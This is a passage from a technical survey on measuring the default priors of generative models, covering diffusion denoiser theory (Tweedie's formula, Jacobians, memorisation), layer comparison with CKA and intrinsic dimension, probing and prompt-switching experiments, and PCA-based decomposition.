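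The researchers also asked the models directly, having them rate single pictures from 1 to 10 and choose between pictures that differed on only one slider. Both methods gave flatter distributions than the chains. They differed most from the chains where the sliders interacted, which makes sense, since moving one slider at a time from a fixed base can't show that a model favours glasses only on older faces. But the chains' sharper distributions aren't necessarily more accurate, as the paper notes.

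These distributions are conditional on a word and cover only the pictures that ten sliders on one generator can produce, so they aren't priors over all pictures.

### How long a chain needs

Zhu and Griffiths stopped after 12 rounds and Hintze and colleagues after 100. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) show how much longer a chain may need to run when its material is text. They had language models repeatedly rephrase the opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles.

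When the model always picked its most probable next token, the chains soon fell into short loops. Qwen2.5-7B alternated endlessly between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini with random sampling for 500 rounds from 450 sentences. In the last 50 rounds, between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one sentence that they had never produced before.

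Geng and colleagues also used the first half of each chain to estimate its long-run distribution, then compared the estimate with the second half. The estimate predicted the second half less well than the frequencies from the first half did. They conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 rounds.

Hintze and colleagues report that the size of the change per round in their picture loops levelled off after about 20 rounds. But a chain can keep moving at a steady pace without having reached its final distribution, and in some of their longer runs the pictures occasionally switched from one motif to another.

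The lifespan chains probably settle quickly because each round discards so much information about the previous prediction. A random age between 1 and 80 reveals little about whether that prediction was 75 or 85, so the model has to rely on its prior. A rephrased sentence, by contrast, keeps nearly all of its meaning, so the starting sentence can influence the chain for hundreds of rounds. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) warns that a similar procedure, which uses language models for its resampling steps, may also take many iterations to converge. For an image model behind a paid interface, each iteration requires paying for at least one image.

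## Reading a diffusion model's prior from how it removes noise

Anyone who can call a model's denoising network directly can give it any noisy picture and get back an estimate of the clean one. Statisticians have known since the 1950s how the best estimate depends on the probability of the data. The network's estimates therefore carry information about the prior that we could get from finished pictures only by counting them.

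### From a guess to a probability

Suppose that y is a clean image x plus random noise of variance σ² in each pixel. Training minimises squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind y, weighted by their probability given y. This average obeys the Tweedie or Miyasawa formula:

E[x | y] = y + σ² · ∇ log p_σ(y)

Here p_σ is the probability density of noisy images, and the gradient ∇ log p_σ(y), called the score, points in the direction where the log density rises fastest. The proof starts from the noisy density, p_σ(y) = ∫ p(x) · g(y − x) dx, where g is the bell curve of the noise. Differentiating its logarithm gives the average of (x − y)/σ² over the possible clean images, which is (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

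Suppose the data are single numbers, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4, and we add noise of variance 1. The noisy data have variance 5, so the gradient of their log density at y is −y/5. At y = 5 the gradient is −1, and the best guess of the original number is 5 + 1 · (−1) = 4. In general the guess is 0.8y.

Someone who knows the noise but not the data can work out the data's variance from the guesses. If the data have variance v, the guess rises with y at a slope of v/(v + 1), so a slope of 0.8 gives v = 0.8/0.2 = 4, the variance of the original data.

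Dividing a diffusion model's noisy latent z_t by α_t gives the form used here, with noise variance (σ_t/α_t)². The preview ẑ₀ is then the network's estimate of E[x | y]. Because this is an average, it can look unlike anything the model would produce. If half of a model's letters were red and half green, the preview from nearly pure noise would be a muddy brown.

### Which patterns the network keeps

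To see how much the possible clean images vary around that average, one needs the slope again. In the example, the slope of 0.8 equals the variance of x once y is known (also 0.8), divided by the noise variance of 1. For images the slope becomes a matrix, the Jacobian J, whose entries give the change in each output pixel per unit change in each input pixel. An ideal denoiser has

J = Cov[x | y] / σ²

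where Cov[x | y] records how the pixels of the possible clean images vary together. The eigenvectors of J are patterns that the denoiser only rescales, each by its own factor λ. A pattern with λ near 1 passes through almost unchanged, and one with λ near 0 disappears.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, computed these patterns for a U-Net trained on 100,000 photographs of faces. The patterns were ripples along the contours of the face and across its smooth areas, and finer ripples had smaller factors.

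To test whether the ripples came from the photographs or from the network, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on pictures of discs that varied in only five ways: horizontal position, vertical position, size, disc brightness and background brightness. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would keep five patterns and remove everything else. The trained network kept close matches to those five, but it also kept ripples along the edge of the disc and across the background, which made it denoise less well than it could have. The disc images don't explain these ripples, so they must reflect the network's inductive bias.

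### Memorising and generalising

The formula describes an ideal denoiser for the distribution it learned from, which in practice is a finite set of training images. This denoiser returns a weighted average of those images, with weights proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). As the noise shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest one, so a sampler using this denoiser could only produce copies, and a model that makes new images has not reached the optimum of its training objective.

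Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested when this happens by training pairs of networks on separate sets of faces, with near-duplicates removed, and then generating images from both networks using the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks reproduced their training images. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that matched nothing in either set.

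A few starting points still led the two networks to different faces. Agreement between the networks doesn't make them right, since both could share the same bias. Both sets came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, so both networks would learn any skew in that collection.

Whether a model memorises its data also depends on how long it is trained. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) reports that networks learn to generate good new samples first and memorise later, and that the time between the two grows with the size of the training set. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found the same order in several models, including Stable Diffusion. A model with enough parameters to memorise its data could therefore still not do so if its developer stopped training early enough.

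### Does the prior come from the architecture or the data?

If the ideal denoiser only copies its training images, something else must lead real networks to produce sensible new ones. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the new images to two properties of convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a nearby patch of the input (locality), and the network handles a patch the same way wherever it appears (equivariance).

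They derived the best denoiser that has both properties. It compares each patch with patches from anywhere in the training images, so different parts of a picture can copy different sources. Given one black and one white training image and patches of 3 × 3 pixels, it can generate a huge number of black-and-white patterns, in all of which every pixel has the majority colour of its own patch.

This denoiser needs no training, apart from fitting the patch size at each step to a trained network. Starting from the same noise, it predicted the images that trained networks produced with a median r² (the share of variance explained) between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. It also reproduced their errors, such as trousers with three legs. In late steps, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, too small to include the other legs. The match was weaker for a network with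 self-attention, with an r² of 0.77.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, object that the theory can't explain the patch size, which has to be measured. In their account, networks rely on nearby pixels because nearby pixels in photographs are correlated. They start from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser. It splits the image into the principal components of the training data and keeps a fraction v/(v + σ²) of each, where v is the variance of the data along that component. This is the same formula that gave 4/(4 + 1) in the one-dimensional example, applied to each component separately.

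Three results support them. A U-Net and a transformer trained on the same small photographs relied on similar areas around a pixel, despite the transformer's weaker bias towards local patterns. On aligned faces, the areas followed correlations across the face, such as those between the eyes, rather than simple neighbourhoods. In the third test, a U-Net trained on pictures that each had a faint letter W added in a random colour developed a W-shaped area of sensitivity, despite its convolutional layers.

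They also tested how well each theory predicts a trained network's pictures on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs. Their own denoiser, which replaces the square patches with areas computed from the data, had an r² of 0.589, compared with 0.408 for the Wiener filter and 0.303 for Kamb and Ganguli's denoiser. A second network trained from a different random start had 0.852, so all three theories leave a good deal unexplained. Kamb and Ganguli reported about 0.90 on the same dataset, so the scores must depend heavily on how each study trained its networks and ran the comparison.

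The W test is good evidence that data can determine which pixels a network uses. But pixel correlations alone can't easily explain another experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, who scrambled the pixels of every face in the same way and trained a network on the result. Scrambling rearranges the Wiener filter without changing its error, so a network that depended only on correlations should have done as well as it would on unscrambled faces, but the network did much worse. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture influences picture quality, but maintain that its main role is to capture patterns in the data.

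In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) kept the training data fixed at 1,000 faces and made small changes to a U-Net. With three pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network, it produced new and fairly realistic faces. With four it mostly copied training images, and with two the faces were badly distorted. Reducing the number of channels made the faces blurry. All of these experiments seem to support Levine and Weiss's conclusion that neither the data nor locality explains the results without the other details of the architecture. Results from U-Nets may also not carry over to newer designs. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found support for the ripple patterns in U-Nets, but not in diffusion transformers.

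### Comparing the probability of two images

The score gives the slope of the log density but not its height. If red letters and green letters form two separate clusters, the slopes near each cluster don't show which cluster is more probable. Adding enough noise merges the clusters, so one can compare their probabilities by following the density from one cluster up through the noise levels and back down to the other.

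In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network that outputs the log density itself. The training fits the gradient of this output with respect to both the image and the noise level. Two such networks, each trained on a separate set of 100,000 images, gave nearly the same probability to every image.

The most probable pictures had small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least probable had dense texture throughout. Brightness had little effect on probability, while higher contrast lowered it. Across 50,000 test photographs, the highest probability density was about 10^14,000 times the lowest.

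A model can assign high density to an image it rarely produces. A uniform grey square, for instance, had a higher density than any of the example photographs. Samplers usually produce textured images because there are vastly more of them than blank ones, even though each has a lower density. Comparing densities is therefore most useful for two pictures that differ in a single attribute, such as the colour of a letter.

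An ordinary denoiser can make this comparison without retraining. Let E₁(t) and E₂(t) be the average squared errors, summed over pixels, when the network recovers images x₁ and x₂ from noise of variance t. For an ideal denoiser, the equations in Guth and colleagues' paper imply

log p(x₂) − log p(x₁) = ½ ∫ [E₁(t) − E₂(t)] / t² dt

with the integral running over all noise levels. The image that the network recovers more accurately is the more probable one. This takes many calls. With 100 noise levels and 10 noise samples at each, Guth and colleagues put the time for 50,000 small images at more than three hours on one graphics card, compared with 12 seconds for their own network.

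### Larger models, prompts and guidance

Most of this evidence comes from very small models. Kadkhodaie and colleagues' main network had 7.6 million parameters and handled images of 80 × 80 pixels. FLUX 3 Image Klein, itself a compact model, has more than 700 times as many. Guth and colleagues used 64 × 64 greyscale images, and Kamb and Ganguli used images no larger than 32 × 32. None of the networks in these studies took a text prompt.

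Adding a prompt c changes the mathematics little. The guess becomes E[x | y, c], and the density becomes that of noisy images given c. If the developer trained the model with some captions removed, an empty prompt approximates the unconditional prior.

Guidance causes more trouble. The usual form calls the network twice and combines the results:

guided guess = guess without prompt + w · (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

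If a prompt narrows the earlier numbers from variance 4 to variance 1, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.5. At w = 4 the guided slope is 0.8 + 4 · (0.5 − 0.8) = −0.4. A slope that stands for a variance can't be negative, so the guided guess is not the average of any set of possible clean images. Setting w to 1 restores the plain guess, but users normally receive guided pictures, so a prior read at w = 1 may differ from the defaults they see. Models distilled to run in very few steps, such as SDXL-Turbo, pose a similar problem because they are no longer trained only to predict the average clean image.

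Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) made the closest attempt at larger scale in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*. They computed the ten strongest patterns for three transformers that generate 256 × 256 pixel ImageNet pictures in a latent space. The models that made better pictures had larger factors, especially in the early and middle steps, although the models' denoising errors were almost indistinguishable. Nudging the input along a model's strongest patterns barely changed the smallest model's guess, but it gave visibly different pictures with the larger models. All three models are much simpler than a commercial text-to-image system, and the study used the patterns to compare models rather than to look for defaults.

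### A procedure for one attribute

Their method needs only ordinary calls to the network. For the colour of a letter, it could go like this:

1. Encode a picture of a grey letter as a latent and add noise. Try several noise levels, since layout and detail settle at different steps.
2. Set w to 1, call the network with "capital letter a", and compute and decode ẑ₀. Some newer networks output a velocity instead of a noise estimate, but it converts to the same guess.
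3. Keep the noisy latent fixed and change the prompt to "dark green capital letter a", "red capital letter a" and so on. If the plain prompt's guess is consistently closest to the dark green one, that suggests a default.
4. To find what else could vary, draw ten random directions v, at right angles to one another and of length one. For each, compute [ẑ₀(z_t + α_t · δ · v) − ẑ₀(z_t)] / δ, where δ is a small number.
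5. Make the ten results perpendicular and of length one again, and repeat step 4 with them about ten times. They settle on the strongest patterns, and their lengths before rescaling approximate the factors λ. This takes about 100 calls for one picture at one noise level.
6. Decode the guess after a push along each pattern, in both directions. Decoding the pattern itself shows little, because it is a direction in latent space and not a picture.

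Repeating all of this with fresh noise and a few different letters guards against relying on one noisy latent that happens to favour green. Another check is whether the Jacobian is roughly symmetric, as a covariance matrix must be. For two directions u and v, the response along u to a push along v should match the response along v to a push along u. If the two differ widely, the factors don't measure the variance of the model's prior.

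## Comparing layers and denoising steps

A denoiser's Jacobian describes the whole network as a single function from noisy images to clean ones. Anyone who has the weights can also record what each layer computes at each denoising step. For the letter A, this could show which layer first encodes the choice of green and how early in the run that choice becomes fixed.

### Recording activations

The usual procedure has four steps:

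1. Choose the inputs. These can be real photographs with noise added, or pictures that the model is generating from prompts.
2. Choose which layers and denoising steps to record.
3. Run the model and save the activations, either averaged over the whole image or position by position.
4. Compare the layers or steps on the same inputs.

Kim and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 real photographs and an empty prompt, so their results concern what the network recognises in an existing picture. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, recorded Stable Diffusion 1.4 while it generated new pictures from web captions, which is closer to what a study of defaults needs.

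Guidance calls the model both with and without the prompt, so there is also a choice of which call to record. Tinaz and colleagues recorded both, at the U-Net's bottleneck and the nearest attention block on either side. They saved the change that each block makes to its input, which leaves out information that passes through unchanged.

The two outer blocks each produce 16 × 16 × 1,280 numbers per picture. At two bytes per number, storing every position for the study's 200,000 prompts takes about 130 GB for one block at one step. Averaging over positions cuts this to about 0.5 GB but loses the information about where things are in the picture.

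DreamReader, the toolkit by Prakash and colleagues, automates much of the bookkeeping. The user lists the model version, prompts, random seeds, modules and steps in a configuration file, and the program runs the combinations and logs the results. TransformerLens, a popular library for similar work, is built for language models. NNsight also works with some diffusion models, but users have to script more of the experiment themselves. DreamReader can also train a small network to predict one module's activations from another's, which directly tests how much the two have in common.

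Step numbers are an unreliable measure of noise level when samplers differ. Step 5 of 15 and step 17 of 50 are both about a third of the way through a run, but the latents may contain quite different amounts of noise. Reporting σ_t/α_t along with the step number would make studies easier to compare.

### Centred kernel alignment

Two layers may have different numbers of neurons, in no matching order, so comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares which inputs produce similar activations within each layer. The score is high if, in both layers, pictures 1 and 2 produce similar activations and picture 3 produces very different ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA as a way to compare neural networks.

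Let X hold one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y hold the other layer's. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose two layers have one neuron each, and their centred responses to three pictures are −1, 0, 1 for the first layer and −1, 1, 0 for the second. Then XᵀY = 1 and XᵀX = YᵀY = 2, so the score is 1/(2 · 2) = 0.25. Doubling the second layer's responses multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 4, so the score stays the same.

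Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change its CKA score, but stretching only one neuron's activations does. An older measure, SVCCA, ignores such stretching. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) applied both measures to recurrent networks trained on three tasks, and both grouped the networks by architecture. According to *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), CKA has the clear advantage of matching corresponding layers in identical networks trained from different random starts, which the older measures failed to do.

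Computing CKA for every pair of layers gives a heatmap of the whole network. According to the summary in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025), such heatmaps of image classifiers showed that the layers of a vision transformer resembled one another throughout the network, while those of a ResNet, a convolutional network, mostly resembled their neighbours.

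CKA can be misleading when there are few inputs. Two layers of random noise, with p neurons each and n inputs, score about p/(p + n). With 1,280 neurons, that is 0.93 for 100 pictures and 0.11 for 10,000. The score is inflated because every picture is most similar to itself in both layers, and CKA counts this as agreement. A corrected version leaves out these self-similarities. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses the problem.

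A few very active neurons can also dominate the score. If both of the one-neuron layers above gain a second neuron that responds 10, −20, 10, the score rises from 0.25 to almost exactly 1, although the original neurons are no more alike than before. The colour of a letter may affect only a small part of a layer's activations, so two layers could score 0.99 even if only one of them contains information about the colour.

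### Intrinsic dimension

The activations of a layer with 1,280 neurons usually vary in far fewer than 1,280 independent ways, and the number of these ways is their intrinsic dimension. If a set of pictures differed only in the angle of one letter, their activations would lie along a curve. A single number would locate each picture on that curve, so the intrinsic dimension would be 1 no matter how much the curve bent.

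One way to estimate it, the TwoNN method, uses only the distances between points. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, describes the method and an improved version of it. For each point, let μ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a small d-dimensional region, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so

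P(μ > x) = x^(−d)

and the most likely value of d, given N points, is N / Σ log μ. On a line, half of the ratios exceed 2. In ten dimensions, half exceed only 1.07, because the neighbours are all at about the same distance.

Noise inflates estimates of intrinsic dimension. If points are scattered slightly above and below a flat sheet, the data appears three-dimensional when the estimate uses neighbours closer together than the thickness of the scatter. The TwoNN method addresses this by discarding points until the remaining neighbours are further apart. Doimo's version, Gride, keeps all the points and uses more distant neighbours. The problem is harder to avoid in diffusion models because every input contains noise by design. At an early denoising step, an estimate from close neighbours may mostly measure the dimension of the noise.

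### Probes and scene layout

Neither CKA nor intrinsic dimension says what a layer represents. A probe does, for one property at a time. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activations by a set of trained weights and adds up the result. (Yamamoto and colleagues have a language model answer questions about the activations at each step instead.)

However, a probe can rely on a property that merely correlates with the one it was trained to predict. If a model's green letters also tended to be larger, for example, a probe could predict colour from size. A probe can also detect a property that the model doesn't use.

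*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023), an early study of this kind, had good controls for both problems. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, in 15 steps each, and kept 617 after removing unsuitable ones. They used other vision models to make two maps of each picture, one marking the main object and the other estimating each pixel's distance from the viewer. They then trained separate linear probes to predict the two maps from each of the network's 16 self-attention layers at each step.

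The object maps were scored with the Dice coefficient, twice the overlapping area of two masks divided by the sum of their areas. At the last denoising step, probes on layers in the expanding part of the U-Net averaged 0.85. The best probe on a network with random weights reached only 0.30, so most of this information must come from training.

The probes did nearly as well by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise, and could already recover an outline of the object at step 2. The object detector found nothing in the half-finished pictures this early, and a depth model failed on one hotel room until step 11. Probes on the image decoder, which receives only the latent, scored 0.15 at step 5. The denoising network evidently represented the layout well before it was visible in the latent.

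To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the object mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They then adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe predicted the shifted mask, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The objects in the new pictures overlapped the shifted masks with a median Dice of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the objects in the original pictures. The layer's activations therefore influence where the object appears, although the match is far from perfect. A similar test on depth reduced the typical error from 1.02 to 0.63.

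### Coarse and fine information

Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on different layers to recognise 37 breeds of cat and dog. They used the same classifier for every layer, but its four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters let it extract information that a linear probe would miss. The table gives its accuracy at two late steps; at t = 25, the picture is almost clean.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy at t = 25 | Accuracy at t = 200 |
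|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (U-Net) | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| | Second expanding block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| DiT (transformer) | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |
| DeepFloyd IF (U-Net working on pixels) | Bottleneck | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| | Second expanding block | 84.1% | 76.1% |

In both U-Nets, the second expanding block is best for telling breeds apart. In Stable Diffusion, accuracy drops sharply in the next block. Kim and colleagues suggest that the later blocks are too specialised in reconstructing the picture to be useful for anything else. For more varied objects, such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck does almost as well as the second expanding block, probably because rough shape is enough to separate them.

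They also measured how specific the directions in their sparse autoencoders were. For each direction, they took the ten pictures that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels, where a lower value means a more specific direction. On the varied objects, the bottleneck scored 9.4 and the second expanding block 21.3. On the pets, all the blocks scored between 8.6 and 9.9.

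This second measure is weaker than it looks because it depends on the arbitrary numbers used to label the categories. A direction that responds to breeds 3 and 4 seems more specific than one that responds to breeds 3 and 30. Labels picked at random from 37 breeds would also have a standard deviation of around 10, so the pet scores are barely better than chance, and the classifier is better evidence about the pets. For 101 equally common categories, chance would be a little under 30, so the bottleneck's 9.4 is much more convincing.

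The best denoising step also depended on the task. Breeds were easiest to recognise at t = 25, while the directions for varied objects were most specific at t = 200. A little noise hides fine detail such as fur but leaves the overall shape.

When Kim and colleagues coloured each position by its main patterns of activation, the U-Net's maps separated the objects in a picture, while the transformer's maps were blurry. They interpret this as a weaker spatial bias in the transformer. That may be right, but DiT learned from labelled photographs and Stable Diffusion from captioned web pictures, which could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' results further complicate the interpretation, because within one U-Net they found more information about depth and objects in the self-attention layers than in the convolutional ones.

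### Predicting the layout from the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study the start of a run, when the latent is pure noise. They first linked each autoencoder direction to the objects that tended to appear where it was active. For new pictures, they used these links to predict where the object named by each noun in the prompt would appear, and compared the prediction with the finished picture.

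Their measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two masks overlap divided by the total area they cover. Predictions from the bottleneck at the first step had an average IoU of about 0.26. For two masks of equal size, about 41% of each would lie within the other. Masks that each covered a quarter of the picture would overlap by 25% on average if placed at random, so the prediction is better than chance but rough. Some of the advantage may come from patterns common to all the pictures, such as having the main object in the middle. The average mask for each noun would be a useful baseline.

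At the first step, the layout could also be partly predicted from the activations of the call without a prompt. That call receives only the noise and an empty prompt, so its activations can't depend on the caption at that step. Either the starting noise already favours certain places for objects, or the prediction relies on where objects usually go. Comparing predictions for the same caption across different samples of starting noise would distinguish these explanations.

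By the middle of the run, the predictions had nearly reached their peak accuracy. Tinaz and colleagues also tried to place ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a book, in a chosen quarter of the picture by changing activations in the bottleneck. This worked 80% of the time early in the run, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end, compared with 25% expected by chance.

The early pushes were much stronger than the later ones (4,000 on the study's scale, compared with 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end). These strengths aren't directly comparable because each step has its own autoencoder, and the middle-stage pushes already distorted the pictures. Still, the study didn't tune the strengths systematically, so the true decline might be less steep. Separate autoencoders also make it hard to follow one direction from step to step. A dictionary shared across layers or steps would make this easier.

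The middle of the run was the best time to intervene on style. Pushing towards a cartoon, a painting or a beach scene in the middle moved 93% of pictures closer to the target, as measured by CLIP, compared with 69% early on and 78% at the end. The test is lenient because any increase in CLIP similarity counts as success, so late pushes often succeeded even though they barely changed the pictures. Early pushes changed the composition without producing the intended style.

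### Switching the prompt midway

A simpler way to find out when a feature of the image becomes fixed is to change the prompt during the run. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) starts with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switches at some step to "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model then checks whether the person in the finished picture is old. Repeating this with the switch at every step, using 100 random starts for each, gives a curve of how often the switch produces an old person.

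This method needs only a sampler that accepts a new prompt partway through, with no access to activations. The study covered five models and about 800 combinations of concept and setting. The curves changed little when the researchers reworded the prompts, and four vision-language models gave similar answers for animals.

Style, weather, season, time of day and colour usually had to be in the prompt early in the denoising run. Age and gender could be added until about the middle, and accessories until later. In SDXL, adding an accessory still worked at least half of the time after 59% of the run. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the equivalent point was 47% for accessories and 31% for physical traits.

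Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally committed earlier than the older models. Both are rectified-flow models, which learn to follow straighter paths from noise to image. But Sammani and colleagues compared the models by timestep, and the amount of noise at a given timestep can differ between models, so some of the difference may come from the noise schedules.

The result for style seems to conflict with Tinaz and colleagues' finding that the middle of the run is best for changing it, but the two studies used different models and set different standards. The prompt switch succeeded only if the picture counted as, say, a sketch, while a slight shift towards a cartoon was enough in Tinaz and colleagues' test. It seems plausible that textures and colours can still move towards a style in the middle of a run, when it is too late to redraw the whole picture in that style.

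The most interesting results for a study of priors concern unusual combinations. The model could add a cat to a living room later in the run than a horse. This might mean that it needs more time to overcome a prior that places horses outdoors, but a horse is also bigger than a cat and requires more of the picture to change. Other examples avoid this problem. SDXL could add a baby later at a playground than at a bus stop, while the reverse was true for a teenager. Medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than in the street, and a suit could be added later in the street. Since the timing for the same concept depends on the setting, the concept's size can't be the whole explanation.

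How late a concept can still enter the image may therefore be a rough measure of how well it fits the model's prior. It does not measure what the model adds by default, because the researchers discarded random starts in which the concept already appeared with the original prompt. When too few starts were left, they steered the model away from the concept. For example, Stable Diffusion 2.1 often adds mountains to "a realistic photo of a landscape", so the curve for mountains would describe only the runs in which mountains did not appear by default or the researchers had suppressed them.

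The researchers also started runs with the concept in the prompt and took it out later. Removal generally stopped working earlier in the run than insertion did. There is therefore no single step at which it becomes fixed whether a person is shown as old, and the timing depends partly on which prompt came first.

### Middle layers in language models

For language models, the comparison is between layers only. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the activations from each layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

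They also measured how widely the tokens of a single prompt spread out in each layer. Suppose that a fraction pᵢ of the total variation lies along direction i. The entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and e^S is the effective number of directions. Two equal directions give 2, while a split of 90% and 10% gives about 1.4. In Pythia, a family of language models that predict the next token, this entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then rose again. The dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training. In BERT, which sees the whole text at once, it was much milder.

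Researchers have also reported that intrinsic dimension peaks at middle depth. This can be consistent with the entropy result above, because that entropy is measured over the tokens within one prompt, while intrinsic dimension is usually measured across many prompts. A layer could place the tokens of each prompt close together while keeping the prompts themselves well apart.

Skean and colleagues also compared five vision transformers. Four became steadily better at classifying images up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, an autoregressive model, which predicts each image patch from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts text. AIM did best in its middle layers, where its entropy also dipped. They conclude that autoregressive training causes the pattern. Doimo's results for Image GPT, another autoregressive image model, are partly similar, in that images of the same category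 were closest together in the middle of the network, where the intrinsic dimension reached a minimum.

But autoregressive training can't be the only cause. DiT is a diffusion model, and in Kim and colleagues' tests its middle blocks also had the most specific directions. Perhaps any network whose last layers have to produce detailed output, whether tokens or noise estimates, holds its most general information earlier.

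A whole layer may also be too coarse a unit of comparison. Skean and colleagues measured entropy inside each layer and found that most of the drop occurred at the residual connections, where the network adds a module's output back to its input. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) extends probing to this finer level.

### Tracing a default through the network

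One could trace the colour of the letter A by generating several hundred letters from the plain prompt, saving the activations and labelling the final colours. A separate probe for each layer and step would then predict whether the letter ends up green. If 90% of the letters are green, always guessing green is right 90% of the time, so a probe with 91% accuracy barely improves on that baseline. The colour becomes readable at the earliest step where a probe is clearly more accurate than the baseline. Switching the prompt to "red capital letter a" at later and later steps would show how late the colour can still change.

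This approach works worst for the strongest defaults, because a probe learns from differences between runs, and if every letter comes out green, the colour doesn't differ. One way round this is to train the probe on prompts that specify a colour, then apply it to runs with the plain prompt. But the probe might learn to recognise the word "green" in the prompt rather than the colour of the letter, so it should first be tested on a prompt that names no colour but gives results of varying colour.

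The step at which a default becomes readable doesn't show where it comes from. A colour such as green that is readable at the first step could come from the text encoder, the starting noise or the denoising network. Changing only the noise shows how much the random start contributes, but it can't separate the text encoder's contribution from the denoising network's, or show why the weights produce green rather than another colour.

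## Reducing activations to a few readable dimensions

A probe can trace the colour of the letter A only after someone has labelled the colours. Methods that compress activations need no labels, so they can find attributes that nobody thought to check. The activations they compress are large. In a single denoising step of SDXL Turbo, the four blocks that most influence the picture together produce 5,120 numbers for each of 256 patches.

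The three common families of methods have different drawbacks. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and discards the rest. Maps made with t-SNE or UMAP preserve close neighbours but distort distances. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can keep much more of the information, but they spread it over thousands of directions that someone has to interpret.

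### Principal component analysis

PCA has four steps:

1. Arrange the activations in a table, with a row for each patch or picture and a column for each neuron. Subtract each column's average.
2. Compute the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the data along it.
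4. Keep the few directions with the largest variances, and describe each row by its coordinates along them.

Suppose two neurons have a covariance matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The two directions therefore have variances of 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the total. Keeping only the first direction reduces a patch with centred activations of 3 and 1 to a single number, (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.8. Converting that number back gives 2 and 2, which preserves the average of the two activations but loses the difference between them.

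No other set of the same number of directions reconstructs the activations with a smaller squared error than the top principal components. But variance is a poor guide to what a reader wants to know. If a letter's position and size affect the activations more than its colour does, the colour may not appear in the top components.

Like a probe, PCA misses a colour that never varies, because step 1 removes it along with the average. Finding defaults with PCA therefore also requires examining the average, for example by comparing it with the average for prompts that name other colours.

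PCA became popular for image generators before diffusion models became popular. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues applied it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce a picture in one pass. They sampled many random inputs, ran PCA on an early layer and then shifted new pictures along each component. Some components changed the viewpoint, the lighting or a person's apparent age.

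*SliderSpace*, by Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), adapts the idea to diffusion models and decomposes what a model can produce for one prompt. It generates many pictures from the prompt, converts them into CLIP vectors and runs PCA on them. For each leading component, it then trains a small add-on to the model's weights that moves pictures along that component. These add-ons act as sliders, much like the ones in Cherep and colleagues' experiments with faces.

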